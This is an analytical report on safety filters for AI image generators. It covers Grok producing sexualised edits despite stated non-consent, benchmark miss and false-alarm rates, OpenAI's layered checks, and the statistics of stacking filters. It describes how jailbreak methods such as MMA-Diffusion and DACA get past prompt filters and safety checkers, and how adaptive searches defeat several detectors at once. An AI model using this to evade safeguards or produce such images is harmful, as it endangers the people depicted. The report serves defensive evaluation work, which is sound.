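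Even after the new rules, Grok's safeguards often failed against undisguised requests. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters asked Grok for sexualised edits and often stated that the person had not agreed. According to Reuters' counts, as reported by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. In a second round five days later, it produced them for 29 of 43 prompts. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

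On this evidence, the Grok case was mainly a failure of policy and coverage, though it also involved some evasion. Users could get harmful images without adversarial prompts or altered pixels. The most important evidence is that competing systems refused these requests, which shows that existing technology could recognise them.

Only one of the three investigations, Canada's, had produced findings by autumn 2026. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case page of the British regulator Ofcom, listed Ofcom's investigation as open on 14 October and narrowed to X's duties on illegal content. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the third, into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok.

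### What would a checker need to see?

The finished picture is enough for a checker to recognize violence and other categories it now misses, but the checker needs a longer list of categories and examples to learn from. An operator can find the missing categories by testing the checker on each category in the service's policy.

Harmful text is also in the finished picture, but the checker has to read the words and judge them together with the scene. A checker that extracted the words and classified them separately would catch a fraudulent letter but miss the sign beside the frozen lake. The studies show that a joint judgement is possible, because they used general-purpose models with suitable instructions to judge the pictures. However, GPT-4o's 74.3% agreement with people suggests that, at least in 2024, such judgements were still unreliable when the harm came from the combination of words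 and scene. The original request can also help, because it may reveal what an ambiguous document is for.

To judge an edited picture of a person, the checker needs the source picture. Comparing the two can show that the edit removed clothing or put a recognisable face into a sexual scene, which the result alone doesn't reveal. The request may provide further evidence, as it did when Reuters' reporters wrote that the subject had refused. xAI later moved towards using such evidence. It told the Canadian investigators that it had improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing, and that it was testing a system that considers a prompt's context. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded in June 2026 that the companies had not yet shown that their safeguards worked.

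Nothing in the source picture, the request or the result shows whether the person pictured consented. A user can claim they did, but the checker can't verify this. X and xAI had no process for obtaining consent and argued that this was the users' responsibility. The Canadian office accepted that verifying consent might be impractical on a general-purpose service, but held that this did not excuse the companies from their duty. An operator that can't verify consent can still refuse all sexualised edits of real people, including the few that the person shown would have agreed to.

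## How much do the two checks catch, alone and together?

Researchers who publish an attack usually test it on one or two checks they choose themselves, so readers can't easily tell a strong attack from a weak check. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin and colleagues ran many checks on the same prompts and pictures, including harmless ones. Companies rarely publish comparable figures for their own services, but OpenAI has for several of its image generators, and for one it measured each check separately.

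### Prompt filters

The benchmark has 10,000 harmless prompts, 3,750 harmful ones in nine categories, and 2,000 from MMA-Diffusion. About half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts are disguised prompts left as the attack produced them, and the rest are cleaned versions containing only dictionary words. The table shows the share of each kind of harmful prompt that a filter caught, and its false alarm rate. The figures for all ordinary harmful prompts are averages of the published category results, weighted by category size.

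| Prompt filter | MMA-Diffusion, disguised | Ordinary sexual prompts | All ordinary harmful prompts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 13.2% | 30.5% | 17% | 1.6% |
| Azure moderation | 63.0% | 45.9% | 17% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.7% | 69.7% | 30% | 0.1% |
| Google moderation | 83.5% | 71.4% | 74% | 9.6% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 98.2% | 75.6% | 46% | 2.2% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 98.1% | 86.9% | 77% | 14.6% |
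| GPT-4o-mini | 98.5% | 89.8% | 79% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 97.1% | 84.3% | 69% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 92.5% | 90% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 97.3% | 86.2% | 84% | 28.7% |

Every filter except the word list caught MMA-Diffusion's prompts more often than they caught ordinary, undisguised sexual prompts. The attack keeps a prompt's embedding close to that of an explicit caption, so a filter that responds to meaning can still detect the sexual content. The original captions were also extremely explicit, which probably made them easier to catch than the average sexual prompt.

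Gibberish in the disguised prompts helped the models detect some of them. When the gibberish was cleaned up, GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 99.1% to 87.5%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 98.5% to 87.9%. Both models still caught most of the prompts, so a filter can usually stop this attack without relying on gibberish.

A high detection rate is less useful if the filter also blocks harmless requests. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 54.8% of the harmless prompts. It classified 61.8% of all test prompts correctly, while a filter that accepted everything would have classified 63.5% correctly. The smaller GPT-4o-mini classified 85.4% correctly.

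GPT-4o may have raised many of its false alarms because it was instructed to flag copyright infringement and any reference to a famous person, which ordinary users' prompts often contain. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, an older collection of supposedly harmful prompts, 35.1% of the prompts were put in the copyright category. GPT-4o caught 88.2% of the copyright prompts and GPT-4o-mini caught 56.2%, so GPT-4o seems to have applied that rule more broadly. Adding sample decisions to the instructions roughly halved both models' false alarms but made both miss more harmful prompts.

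A low detection rate can also reflect a high threshold. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 30% of ordinary harmful prompts, but it was the best of all the filters at ranking prompts. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, it scored the harmful one higher about 93% of the time. The harmful prompts in this measure include MMA-Diffusion's. An operator could therefore catch many more harmful prompts by lowering the threshold, but would also get more false alarms. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered only "safe" or "unsafe", so an operator would have to change the models' instructions instead.

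The word list had the opposite problem from GPT-4o: it missed most of the harmful prompts. Jin and colleagues write that the list produces many false alarms, but their own results show a rate of only 1.6%.

The benchmark also tested Llama Guard 3, which flagged none of the 5,750 harmful prompts. It is more likely that the model was set up wrongly than that it missed every prompt when working properly, so this result is weak evidence of how well it detects harmful prompts.

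Even a small false alarm rate affects many people on a large service. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion pictures a week with its tools. At that volume, one wrong refusal per thousand requests would mean about 4 million wrong refusals a week. This helps explain why a commercial moderation tool might come with a threshold that lets so much through.

### Safety checkers

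For the picture tests, Jin and colleagues collected 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful pictures from ten generators, and people again labeled them. The harmful pictures came from prompts in the benchmark, and nobody had altered their pixels to mislead a checker.

| Safety checker | Harmful pictures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Azure moderation | 21.4% | 0.1% |
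| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| Multihead Detector, fine-tuned | 54.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |

Only GPT-4o caught much more than half of the harmful pictures. An attacker would therefore have a fair chance of getting past the Multihead Detector without any perturbation. This detector appears to be the checker called MHSC in the MMA-Diffusion tests.

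Choosing a better checker can reduce both kinds of error. The Multihead Detector caught more harmful pictures than Q16 and had fewer false alarms, and GPT-4o improved on both. GPT-4o was also far better at judging pictures than prompts, with a false alarm rate of 2.9% for pictures and 54.8% for prompts. Its instructions for pictures left out copyright, which supports the explanation above. The difference could also be partly because a finished picture leaves less to guess than a prompt does.

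OpenAI's moderation tool ranked harmful and harmless pictures no better than chance, so changing its threshold would not have helped. Either the tool was unsuited to these pictures or there was a problem with how it was used in the test.

The reported false alarm rates are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use. Jin and colleagues generated the harmless pictures from prompts that an automatic score ranked among the least harmful in a large collection. A real service also receives many borderline requests, such as those for medical illustrations and war scenes, on which a checker is more likely to be wrong.

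The results table also has no row for Stable Diffusion's built-in checker, although the paper lists it among the checkers evaluated. Readers therefore can't use the benchmark to compare this checker, which MMA-Diffusion was designed to beat, with the others.

### Both checks in series

Jin and colleagues then combined GPT-4o-mini as the prompt filter with the Multihead Detector as the safety checker. They tried five text attacks on 400 harmful requests, 50 in each of eight categories. GPT-4o classified the pictures that got through as harmful or not, and people reviewed its labels. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 as shares of all disguised prompts.

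| Attack | Passed both checks | Passed and judged harmful | Also confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0% |
| MMA-Diffusion, text only | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 7.00% | 6.75% |
| PGJ | 51.75% | 5.75% | 5.50% |
| DACA | 57.00% | 8.25% | 8.00% |

DACA and PGJ use a language model to reword requests in ordinary English. More than half of their prompts passed both checks, but most of the resulting pictures were harmless. For DACA, 228 of 400 prompts passed, and only 33 of those produced harmful pictures. The rewording often removed the harmful content along with the suspicious words, so the bypass rate alone greatly exaggerates how well these attacks work.

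MMA-Diffusion's result of 4.75% (19 of 400) in Jin and colleagues' tests is far below the 83% and 85% in its own tests, but it does not refute them because the tests differed. Yang and colleagues filtered prompts with a word list that the attack had been designed to avoid. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which judges meaning, and nobody adapted the prompts to it. They also left out the picture attack, which was designed to defeat a safety checker, and used requests from many categories, whereas the original tests on open models covered only sexual content.

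The result shows that prompts made to evade a word list work poorly against a service with a language-model filter. It is much weaker evidence of how well such a service would resist an adaptive attacker.

Changing the generator made little difference. MMA-Diffusion succeeded on 17 to 21 of the 400 requests with each of the seven generators in the results table, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to newer models such as FLUX.1. The checks stayed the same, so they were probably what limited the attack.

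These success rates leave out the benchmark's fourth condition, that the picture match the original request, according to the formula in Jin and colleagues' supplement. MMA-Diffusion's success rate equals its bypass rate even though its pictures had an average match score of only 58%. DACA's score was 30%. If the successful pictures had the same scores, including the fourth condition would lower both attacks' success rates to about 2.5% to 3%.

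The bypass rates are also odd, because they equal the success rates on all seven generators for MMA-Diffusion, SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell. The percentages imply that 367 pictures from these attacks passed both checks and that GPT-4o judged all of them harmful. For DACA on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it judged only about one in seven of the passing pictures to be harmful. Perhaps the researchers recorded a bypass for the first three attacks only when the picture was harmful, but the paper doesn't explain the match.

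Human review removed very few of the successes (1 of DACA's 33, for example). However, the human-confirmed rate counts only pictures that GPT-4o had already judged harmful. GPT-4o missed 13.6% of harmful pictures when it was used as a safety checker in the earlier test, so the true success rates may be a little higher.

The test doesn't report results for undisguised requests, so we can't tell how much the attacks helped. GPT-4o-mini missed about 21% of ordinary harmful prompts in the first test, and the Multihead Detector missed 46.5% of harmful pictures in the second. Given these miss rates, undisguised requests might have succeeded about as often as the attacks did.

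The separate tests also can't be combined to explain the stack's results. GPT-4o-mini let through only 1.5% of MMA-Diffusion's published prompts, but at least 4.75% of prompts got past it in the stack test. The stack test used different requests, and the supplement lists separate instructions for the filter in that test.

### What an extra refusal costs

Deployed services often have more than two checks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes those around the image generator the company added to ChatGPT in March 2025. The chat model can first refuse a request. Classifiers can then block the prompt or an uploaded picture, and further checks can block the finished picture.

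OpenAI tested the stack with and without the chat model's refusals, using three sets of requests. One came from outside testers who had tried to break the safeguards, one from an automated system that imitated such attempts, and one from scenarios meant to resemble real use. The table shows OpenAI's scores converted into error rates.

| Requests | Unsafe output: without chat refusals | Unsafe output: with | Wrong refusals: without | Wrong refusals: with |
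|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated attacks | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the outside testers' requests, adding the chat model's refusals removed about a third of unsafe outputs but more than doubled wrong refusals. The tradeoff was worse for automated attacks, where unsafe outputs fell by only 0.6 percentage points and wrong refusals rose by 6.9 points. The extra check changed little on realistic requests.

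The increase in wrong refusals also depended on the subject. For the outside testers' violent, abusive or hateful requests, chat refusals cut unsafe outputs from 8.6% to 4.8% and raised wrong refusals from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic requests, unsafe outputs fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and wrong refusals rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. OpenAI's policy allows a good deal of violence in fiction and art, so it may be harder to tell from the conversation alone which violent requests are acceptable.

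These rates aren't quite miss rates and false alarm rates. OpenAI doesn't state whether it divided the unsafe outputs by all requests or only by those that should have failed. An automatic grader produced the scores, which may not be simple counts. One set of 25 requests has a safety score of 0.999, which would be impossible if each request either passed or failed.

An operator can choose which error to accept, as OpenAI did with one of its checks on uploads. At launch, OpenAI did not allow edits to realistic pictures of children, and it used a classifier to find them. In a test, the classifier recognised 97% of the pictures of children but only 77.6% of the pictures of adults. About one in five pictures that it labelled as showing a child did not show one. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some adults could not edit their own photographs.

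### Removing one check at a time

The 2025 tests measure the prompt and picture checks together, so they can't show what each contributes. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports results for each. OpenAI generated pictures from prompts designed to break its rules, then had an automatic grader judge each picture ten times and used the consensus. For the pictures that broke the rules, OpenAI recorded whether the prompt filter would have blocked the request and whether the safety checker would have blocked the picture.

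The company ran the test in the standard "instant" mode and in "thinking" mode, where the system reasons about the request before making a picture. The table shows how many of the harmful pictures would have reached the user with each arrangement.

| Checks in place | Missed in instant mode | Missed in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter only | 156 of 685 (22.8%) | 242 of 464 (52.2%) |
| Safety checker only | 87 of 685 (12.7%) | 107 of 464 (23.1%) |
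| Both | 27 of 685 (3.9%) | 58 of 464 (12.5%) |

In instant mode, the safety checker alone missed 87 pictures, the prompt filter alone missed 156, and the two together missed 27. The safety checker therefore caught 129 pictures that the prompt filter missed, while the prompt filter caught 60 that the safety checker missed. This is the most direct public evidence that a second check adds protection on a deployed system, at least against a fixed set of prompts.

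Both checks did worse in thinking mode, and the prompt filter missed more than half of the harmful pictures. OpenAI trains this mode to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture when it can, and only 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in instant mode. The remaining harmful pictures probably came from less obviously harmful requests, which would also be harder for the filter to catch.

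The two modes therefore reached almost the same overall result in different ways. OpenAI reports that 99.1% of outputs were safe in instant mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. Those figures include the many harmless pictures that never needed blocking. Operators can better judge the checks by the share of harmful pictures they caught, 96.1% and 87.5% respectively.

The thinking-mode figures are also less precise than you would expect from the number of pictures. OpenAI got too few harmful pictures from its 3,112 prompts the first time, so it reran the prompts until it had 6,944 pictures. A single difficult prompt could therefore account for several of the 58 misses.

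The card gives no false alarm rates, so it doesn't show how many acceptable requests the stack refused in achieving these results. The 2025 figures suggest it could be many. Using a consensus of ten judgements may also have excluded borderline pictures, which would make the checks look better than they are.

Ye and colleagues' split requests and Xie and colleagues' disguised requests for harmful text succeeded most of the time on the same model. Both groups may have defined harm more broadly than OpenAI's rules do, and both chose requests that suited their attacks. Even so, these results are a reason not to read 99.1% as the chance of stopping a determined attacker.

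### Uneven protection

OpenAI published results by category for ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026. Sunburst, one of its two models, produced and released harmful pictures for 1.09% of the prompts in a new adversarial test. The safety stack blocked the output for another 21.9%. If every blocked output would have been harmful, the stack caught about 95% of the harmful outputs.

That rate varied greatly by subject. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with 193 prompts, of which the stack blocked 172 and missed 1. Those for violent and non-violent wrongdoing are consistent with 245 prompts, of which it blocked 25 and missed 7. So the stack let through about 22% of the harmful pictures about wrongdoing but less than 1% of the sexual ones. Seven pictures are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large enough that the overall figure alone could mislead readers.

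The checks also mattered more for sexual prompts than for wrongdoing prompts. Only 10.4% of the sexual prompts led to a harmless picture, so the checks had to stop almost everything. For wrongdoing, 86.9% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, perhaps because the generator often failed to produce anything usable or made a harmless version of what was asked. A category can therefore have few harmful outputs even when its checks are fairly weak, and a more capable generator could produce more of them.

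OpenAI had added its combined analysis of uploads and prompts by this time, but these results can't show whether it helped. The card has no figures for separate checks. Harmful outputs fell from 1.64% for Images 2.0 to 1.09% for Sunburst, but OpenAI found no statistically significant improvement overall or in any category.

The 1.64% rate is also almost twice the roughly 0.9% that OpenAI's April card implies for Images 2.0 in instant mode. The September test may have used harder prompts, a different grader or updated checks, so comparing headline figures from two cards would be misleading even for the same product.

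XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation of two other companies' generators, is less flattering. It gives a safe rate of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream 4.5 on T2ISafety, a public set of test prompts. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter prompts to make the pictures milder. Seedream 4.5 mostly either blocked a request or let it through unchanged, and the pictures that got through were often highly toxic.

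The two companies can't be ranked against OpenAI on these rates, because the prompts and the standards for a safe picture were different. But the contrast between the two models matches what OpenAI found in thinking mode. A failed check does less damage when the generator makes a milder picture.

### Harm that the labels leave out

All these rates depend on someone deciding which prompts and pictures are harmful. When people relabelled 8,797 supposedly harmful prompts from earlier collections, Jin and colleagues found that 36.8% were safe or irrelevant to image safety. Under the old labels, a filter that correctly accepted those prompts would have appeared to miss more than a third of the harmful ones.

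Errors in the other direction are harder to find. In *CuRSE-Bench*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) studied scenes that look ordinary in most of the world but carry an insulting, political or religious meaning in one region. They built 10,709 such prompts for six regions from documented symbols and practices, and had at least one native speaker from the region review each prompt they kept. For comparison, they included 2,648 prompts whose harm doesn't depend on local knowledge.

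The researchers then asked a language model to rate each prompt's harm from 0 to 10, once with no cultural background and once in the role of an expert from each region. The model rated the culture-specific prompts 0.82 points lower on average without the background than in the role of the relevant regional expert. Its ratings of the comparison prompts were about the same either way. The researchers found the same blind spot in moderation tools already in use.

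A gap of 0.82 points is modest, and a model playing a regional expert is an imperfect substitute for people who live in the region. A judge without cultural context can also be too strict. When Jang and colleagues rescored an older set of test prompts, a judge with no cultural background gave the health advice prompts an average score of 6.8, while judges in three regional roles gave them between 3.2 and 4.1.

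Operators may not notice such a gap if they label their tests by the same policy their checks follow. They would label a picture of a local insult as harmless, so neither check's miss rate nor the combined miss rate would include the failure.

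## How should the value of a second filter be calculated?

A second filter helps only by catching harmful requests that the first one misses. Its overall miss rate doesn't show how many of these it will catch, because requests that get past the first filter may also be unusually hard for the second. An operator therefore needs to know the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful requests that both filters miss, and how many more harmless requests the second filter blocks.

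### The joint miss rate

Let m₁ be the prompt filter's miss rate and m₂ the safety checker's. A harmful picture reaches the user only if both miss:

P(both miss) = m₁ × P(checker misses, given that the prompt filter missed)

If the two filters' misses are independent, the checker does as well on these requests as on any others, and the joint miss rate is m₁ × m₂. Otherwise the formula needs a correction, the covariance:

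P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive if the filters tend to miss the same requests, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

For example, a service could use GPT-4o-mini as its prompt filter and the Multihead Detector as its safety checker. Jin and colleagues measured miss rates of 16.05% for the filter, including MMA-Diffusion's prompts, and 46.48% for the checker. They used separate sets of prompts and pictures, so combining the rates illustrates the method but doesn't estimate how a real service would perform.

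Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the prompt filter lets 1,605 through. If the checker misses its usual 46.48% of those, 746 harmful pictures reach users, or 7.46% of the original requests. The table shows how much the actual figure could differ.

| Overlap between misses | Checker's miss rate on requests that passed the prompt filter | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 46.48% | 7.46% |
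| Complete | 100% | 16.05% |

With complete overlap, the checker catches nothing that the prompt filter missed, so adding it doesn't reduce the number of harmful pictures at all.

For any two filters, the joint miss rate lies within these limits:

max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(m₁, m₂)

The upper limit holds because the requests that get past both filters can't outnumber those the better filter misses alone. The lower limit is above zero only for very weak filters. If one missed 60% of harmful requests and the other 70%, at least 30% would get past both, because the two shares add up to 130%.

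To find the joint miss rate, an operator has to run both filters on the same harmful requests. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and found that the two filters' misses were close to independent. If they were fully independent, the joint miss rate in instant mode would be 2.9%, or about 20 of the 685 harmful pictures. The actual rate was 3.9%, or 27 pictures. In thinking mode, the expected rate was 12.0% and the actual rate was 12.5%.

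The covariance was therefore slightly positive in both modes, though chance could explain the difference in thinking mode and perhaps in instant mode too. Complete overlap would have given much higher rates, 12.7% and 23.1%.

### Why filters miss the same requests

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) studied the same problem for systems that detect computer intrusions. They explain that two detectors' misses can be correlated even if neither detector affects the other, because some attacks are harder to detect than others, and an attack that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other.

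Their formula gives each attack x its own pair of miss rates, θ₁(x) and θ₂(x). If the detectors are independent for each particular attack, both miss x with probability θ₁(x) × θ₂(x). Even then, the average of these products over all attacks differs from the product of the two average miss rates by the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

Suppose 80% of harmful requests are plain and 20% are subtle. The table compares two invented checkers that could work behind the same prompt filter. They have the same overall miss rate but different weaknesses.

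| Requests | Prompt filter misses | Overlapping checker misses | Complementary checker misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (80%) | 5% | 35.6% | 55.6% |
| Subtle (20%) | 60.25% | 90% | 10% |
| All | 16.05% | 46.48% | 46.48% |

With the overlapping checker, the joint miss rate is 0.8 × 5% × 35.6% + 0.2 × 60.25% × 90%, or about 12.3%. With the complementary checker, it is 3.4%. An operator who knew only the overall miss rates would expect 7.46% with either checker.

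Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately for each kind of attack. Separate results can also give a tighter upper limit on the joint miss rate. In each row, the two filters together can't miss more attacks than the better filter misses alone. For the complementary checker, the limit is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%, even if the two filters' misses overlap completely within each row.

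Real filters' miss rates vary this much between kinds of request. In Jin and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini missed 2.3% of prompts about abuse but 34.9% of those about disinformation. An image checker that looks for nudity and gore would probably also do badly on disinformation, which would raise the covariance.

Littlewood and Strigini describe three ways to make misses overlap less:

- **Separation** keeps the filters away from shared causes of failure, for example by having different teams build them. Independence is the best result it can aim for.
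- **Forced diversity** makes the filters work differently, so that the same difficulty may affect them in different ways.
- **Tailored diversity** chooses one filter to be strong where the other is known to be weak, as the complementary checker is.

A prompt filter and a safety checker have some forced diversity because one checks text and the other checks images. They can still miss the same requests if both rely on CLIP or follow the same incomplete policy. If neither filter covers a kind of harm, their joint miss rate for it is 100%.

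Buying the two filters from different companies may not make them independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models' errors on numerical estimation questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme questions counted for less. Models from the same family did not have clearly more similar errors than models from different families.

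Neither study tested safety filters, and their findings differ on how much a shared origin matters. Both found that models from different developers can have strongly correlated errors. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written versions of a software program also often failed on the same inputs, but systems that combined several versions were still much more reliable on average than a single version.

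### Repeated tries

A joint miss rate describes one try, and many services allow more. If each try had an independent 7.46% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0746)¹⁰ = 53.9%

The prompt filter alone would block 82.6% of attempts. A user would need about four tries for an even chance of getting a harmful picture past it, and about nine to get one past both the filter and the safety checker. By this measure, the safety checker adds about five tries for a persistent user.

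Tries are rarely independent, though, because a prompt filter will usually give the same answer to the same prompt. If a user submitted an identical prompt ten times, the 83.95% of prompts that the filter blocks would never succeed. Nearly all the rest would succeed at least once, if the checker had a separate 46.48% chance of missing each new picture. The overall success rate would be about 16%, far below the 53.9% for independent tries.

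A user who rewords the request each time gives the prompt filter new chances to miss, so the success rate after ten tries would be higher. How much higher depends on how differently the filter processes the new wordings.

### What a second filter costs

False alarms accumulate in a stack. If GPT-4o-mini's false alarm rate is 13.76% and the Multihead Detector's is 4.18%, and the two are independent, the combined rate is:

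1 − (1 − 0.1376) × (1 − 0.0418) = 17.4%

Overlap makes less difference for false alarms than for misses. The combined false-alarm rate would be 13.76% if the prompt filter also blocked every harmless request that the checker blocked, and 17.94% if there was no overlap. Overlap in false alarms helps the operator, so the ideal pair of filters would wrongly block the same harmless requests but miss different harmful ones.

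We have to convert these percentages into numbers of requests, because most people ask for harmless pictures. Suppose a service receives a million requests and one in a thousand is harmful. The table shows the results for the prompt filter alone, the stack, and a stack with a third filter that has the same error rates as the safety checker and is independent of both other filters.

| Filters | Harmful requests caught, of 1,000 | Harmless requests blocked, of 999,000 | Additional harmless requests blocked per additional harmful one caught |
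|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | 840 | 137,000 | 164 |
| Prompt filter and safety checker | 925 | 173,000 | 419 |
| With a third filter | 965 | 208,000 | 864 |

In this example, each new filter blocks about 35,000 more harmless requests but has fewer harmful ones left to catch. The number of harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one caught therefore roughly doubles with each new filter, even though the filters are independent.

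With the two-filter stack, only about one blocked request in 190 would be harmful. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a detector when attacks are rare. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the stack's false alarm rate would have to fall from 17.4% to about 0.09%. Raising the detection rate from 92.5% to 100% would hardly change the proportion.

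The same filters offer a much better trade-off where harmful requests are common. If one request in ten were harmful, the safety checker would block about four harmless requests for each additional harmful one it caught, instead of 419. An operator might therefore use a strict second filter only for a feature that people often misuse.

The two errors also differ in severity. Wrongly refusing a holiday picture is a nuisance, but releasing a sexual picture of a real child is a serious crime and can do lasting damage. An operator can use the calculation to work out how many harmless requests the service would refuse to stop one more harmful picture, but must still decide whether that trade is acceptable.

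### Comparing two filters with one

Part of a second filter's benefit comes from refusing more requests. A single filter can also catch more harmful requests if it refuses more often, so a fair comparison sets the single filter to the same false alarm rate as the two filters combined.

*Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, 2007) shows how to make this comparison even for a filter with no adjustable threshold. Suppose the prompt filter runs alone, and the service refuses a random 4.18% of the requests that pass it. The false alarm rate rises to 17.4%, the same as the stack's, and the detection rate rises from 83.95% to 84.6%. If misses are independent, the stack catches 92.5%, which is clearly better than the prompt filter with random refusals.

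With complete overlap, the stack would catch only 83.95% of harmful requests. If its false alarm rate were still 17.4%, it would do slightly worse than random refusals.

The same comparison can rule out a single filter. In Jin and colleagues' prompt test, GPT-4o caught 90.8% of all harmful prompts with a false alarm rate of 54.8%. If GPT-4o-mini also refused enough prompts at random to reach that false alarm rate, it would catch 91.6%. GPT-4o caught more harmful prompts than GPT-4o-mini only because it refused many more requests.

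Barreno and colleagues prove that blocking a request when either filter objects is always one of the best ways to combine two independent filters, as long as each is better than chance. "Best" here means that no other rule catches more harmful items at the same false alarm rate. They also give an example of dependent filters for which the rule fails:

| Decision rule | Harmful items caught | False alarm rate |
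|---|---|---|
| Stronger filter alone | 70% | 20% |
| Weaker filter alone | 42.5% | 40% |
| Block if either objects | 80% | 50% |
| Stronger filter with random refusals | 81.25% | 50% |

Among the items that the stronger filter passes, the weaker one blocks a third of the harmful ones but 37.5% of the harmless ones. Random refusals would do better, because they would block equal shares of both. At a minimum, a second filter must block a larger share of the harmful requests that reach it than of the harmless ones. An overall test could miss the weaker filter's failure to meet this standard, because the filter does slightly better than chance across all items.

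Beating random refusals is a low standard, however, because an operator could instead buy one better filter. As a safety checker, GPT-4o missed 13.6% of the harmful pictures in Jin and colleagues' test, with a false alarm rate of 2.9%. With enough random refusals to raise that rate to 17.4%, it would miss 11.5%. If these rates held on the same requests, the two-filter stack would beat GPT-4o if its filters erred independently, missing 7.46%, but would do worse with the overlapping checker, missing 12.3%. So whether two mediocre filters are better than one good one can depend on the covariance of their errors.

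### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the formula

The joint miss rate is an average over some mixture of requests, and an attacker can change the mixture. With the overlapping checker in the earlier example, 12.3% of all harmful requests get past both filters, but 54.2% of the subtle ones do. An attacker who sends only subtle requests would therefore succeed more than half the time.

With the complementary checker, the joint miss rate is 2.8% for plain requests and 6.0% for subtle ones, so an attacker gains little by switching between the two kinds. But an attacker can search among the subtle requests for the few that both filters miss most often. Against someone with enough time and information, the stack's strength depends on its weakest point rather than its average. For example, the word list that MMA-Diffusion was designed to avoid reduced its success rate in image editing by only about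 three percentage points.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities are useful even against deliberate attacks, because a system's owner is still uncertain about who will attack, how, and when. Some security specialists have concluded the opposite. Littlewood and Strigini suggest measuring the average time until the first successful intrusion. Later intrusions need a separate estimate, because an attacker who finds a weakness may use it heavily until someone fixes it. A stack of filters that lets through one request in ten thousand could therefore release thousands of harmful pictures if that request is easy to repeat or share.

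#### Three detectors against one search

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested attacks on several defences at once. It combined three detectors other researchers had designed to spot pictures altered to mislead an image classifier. Any one detector could reject a picture, as in a stack of safety checks. The attacker knew how the classifier and all three detectors worked.

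He and colleagues measured how much they had to alter a picture to succeed. The average change, measured as the distance between the original and altered pixels, was 0.11 without detectors and 0.18 with all three. That is about 60% larger but still too small for people to notice.

The detectors had different weaknesses. Pictures altered to fool one of them fooled the other two only 18% and 21% of the time. But those pictures came from a search that targeted only one detector. When the search targeted all three, it found small changes that got past them all. Low transfer between detectors is therefore good evidence that a combination will block most attacks designed for one of them, but much weaker evidence that it will block attacks designed for all of them.

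He et al. found the same pattern in a defence whose parts were chosen to complement each other. The defence compared a classifier's outputs for the original picture, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and rejected the picture if the outputs differed too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy on pictures of handwritten digits, half of them altered by attacks that ignored the defence. An adaptive attack by He et al. succeeded on every digit they tried, though it needed changes 23.3% larger than it did against colour reduction alone. On small colour photographs, the combined defence was easier to beat than colour reduction alone.

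These experiments gave the attacker more advantages than someone attacking an image service would usually have. The attacker knew every detail of the defences and could change the exact pixels that the detectors examined, which a user of an image generator can't do. The experiments also measured the size of the change needed, which can't be converted into a joint miss rate. They show that defences that miss ordinary attacks independently may still give little protection against a search designed to evade all of them together.

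#### Do more varied defences help?

Later researchers argued that He and colleagues had combined too few defences. Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, trained up to 72 classifiers, each on pictures altered in a different way, such as by rotating them or removing noise. The classifiers then decided together, for example by majority vote. Against attackers who didn't know about the defence, larger and more varied groups usually made fewer errors.

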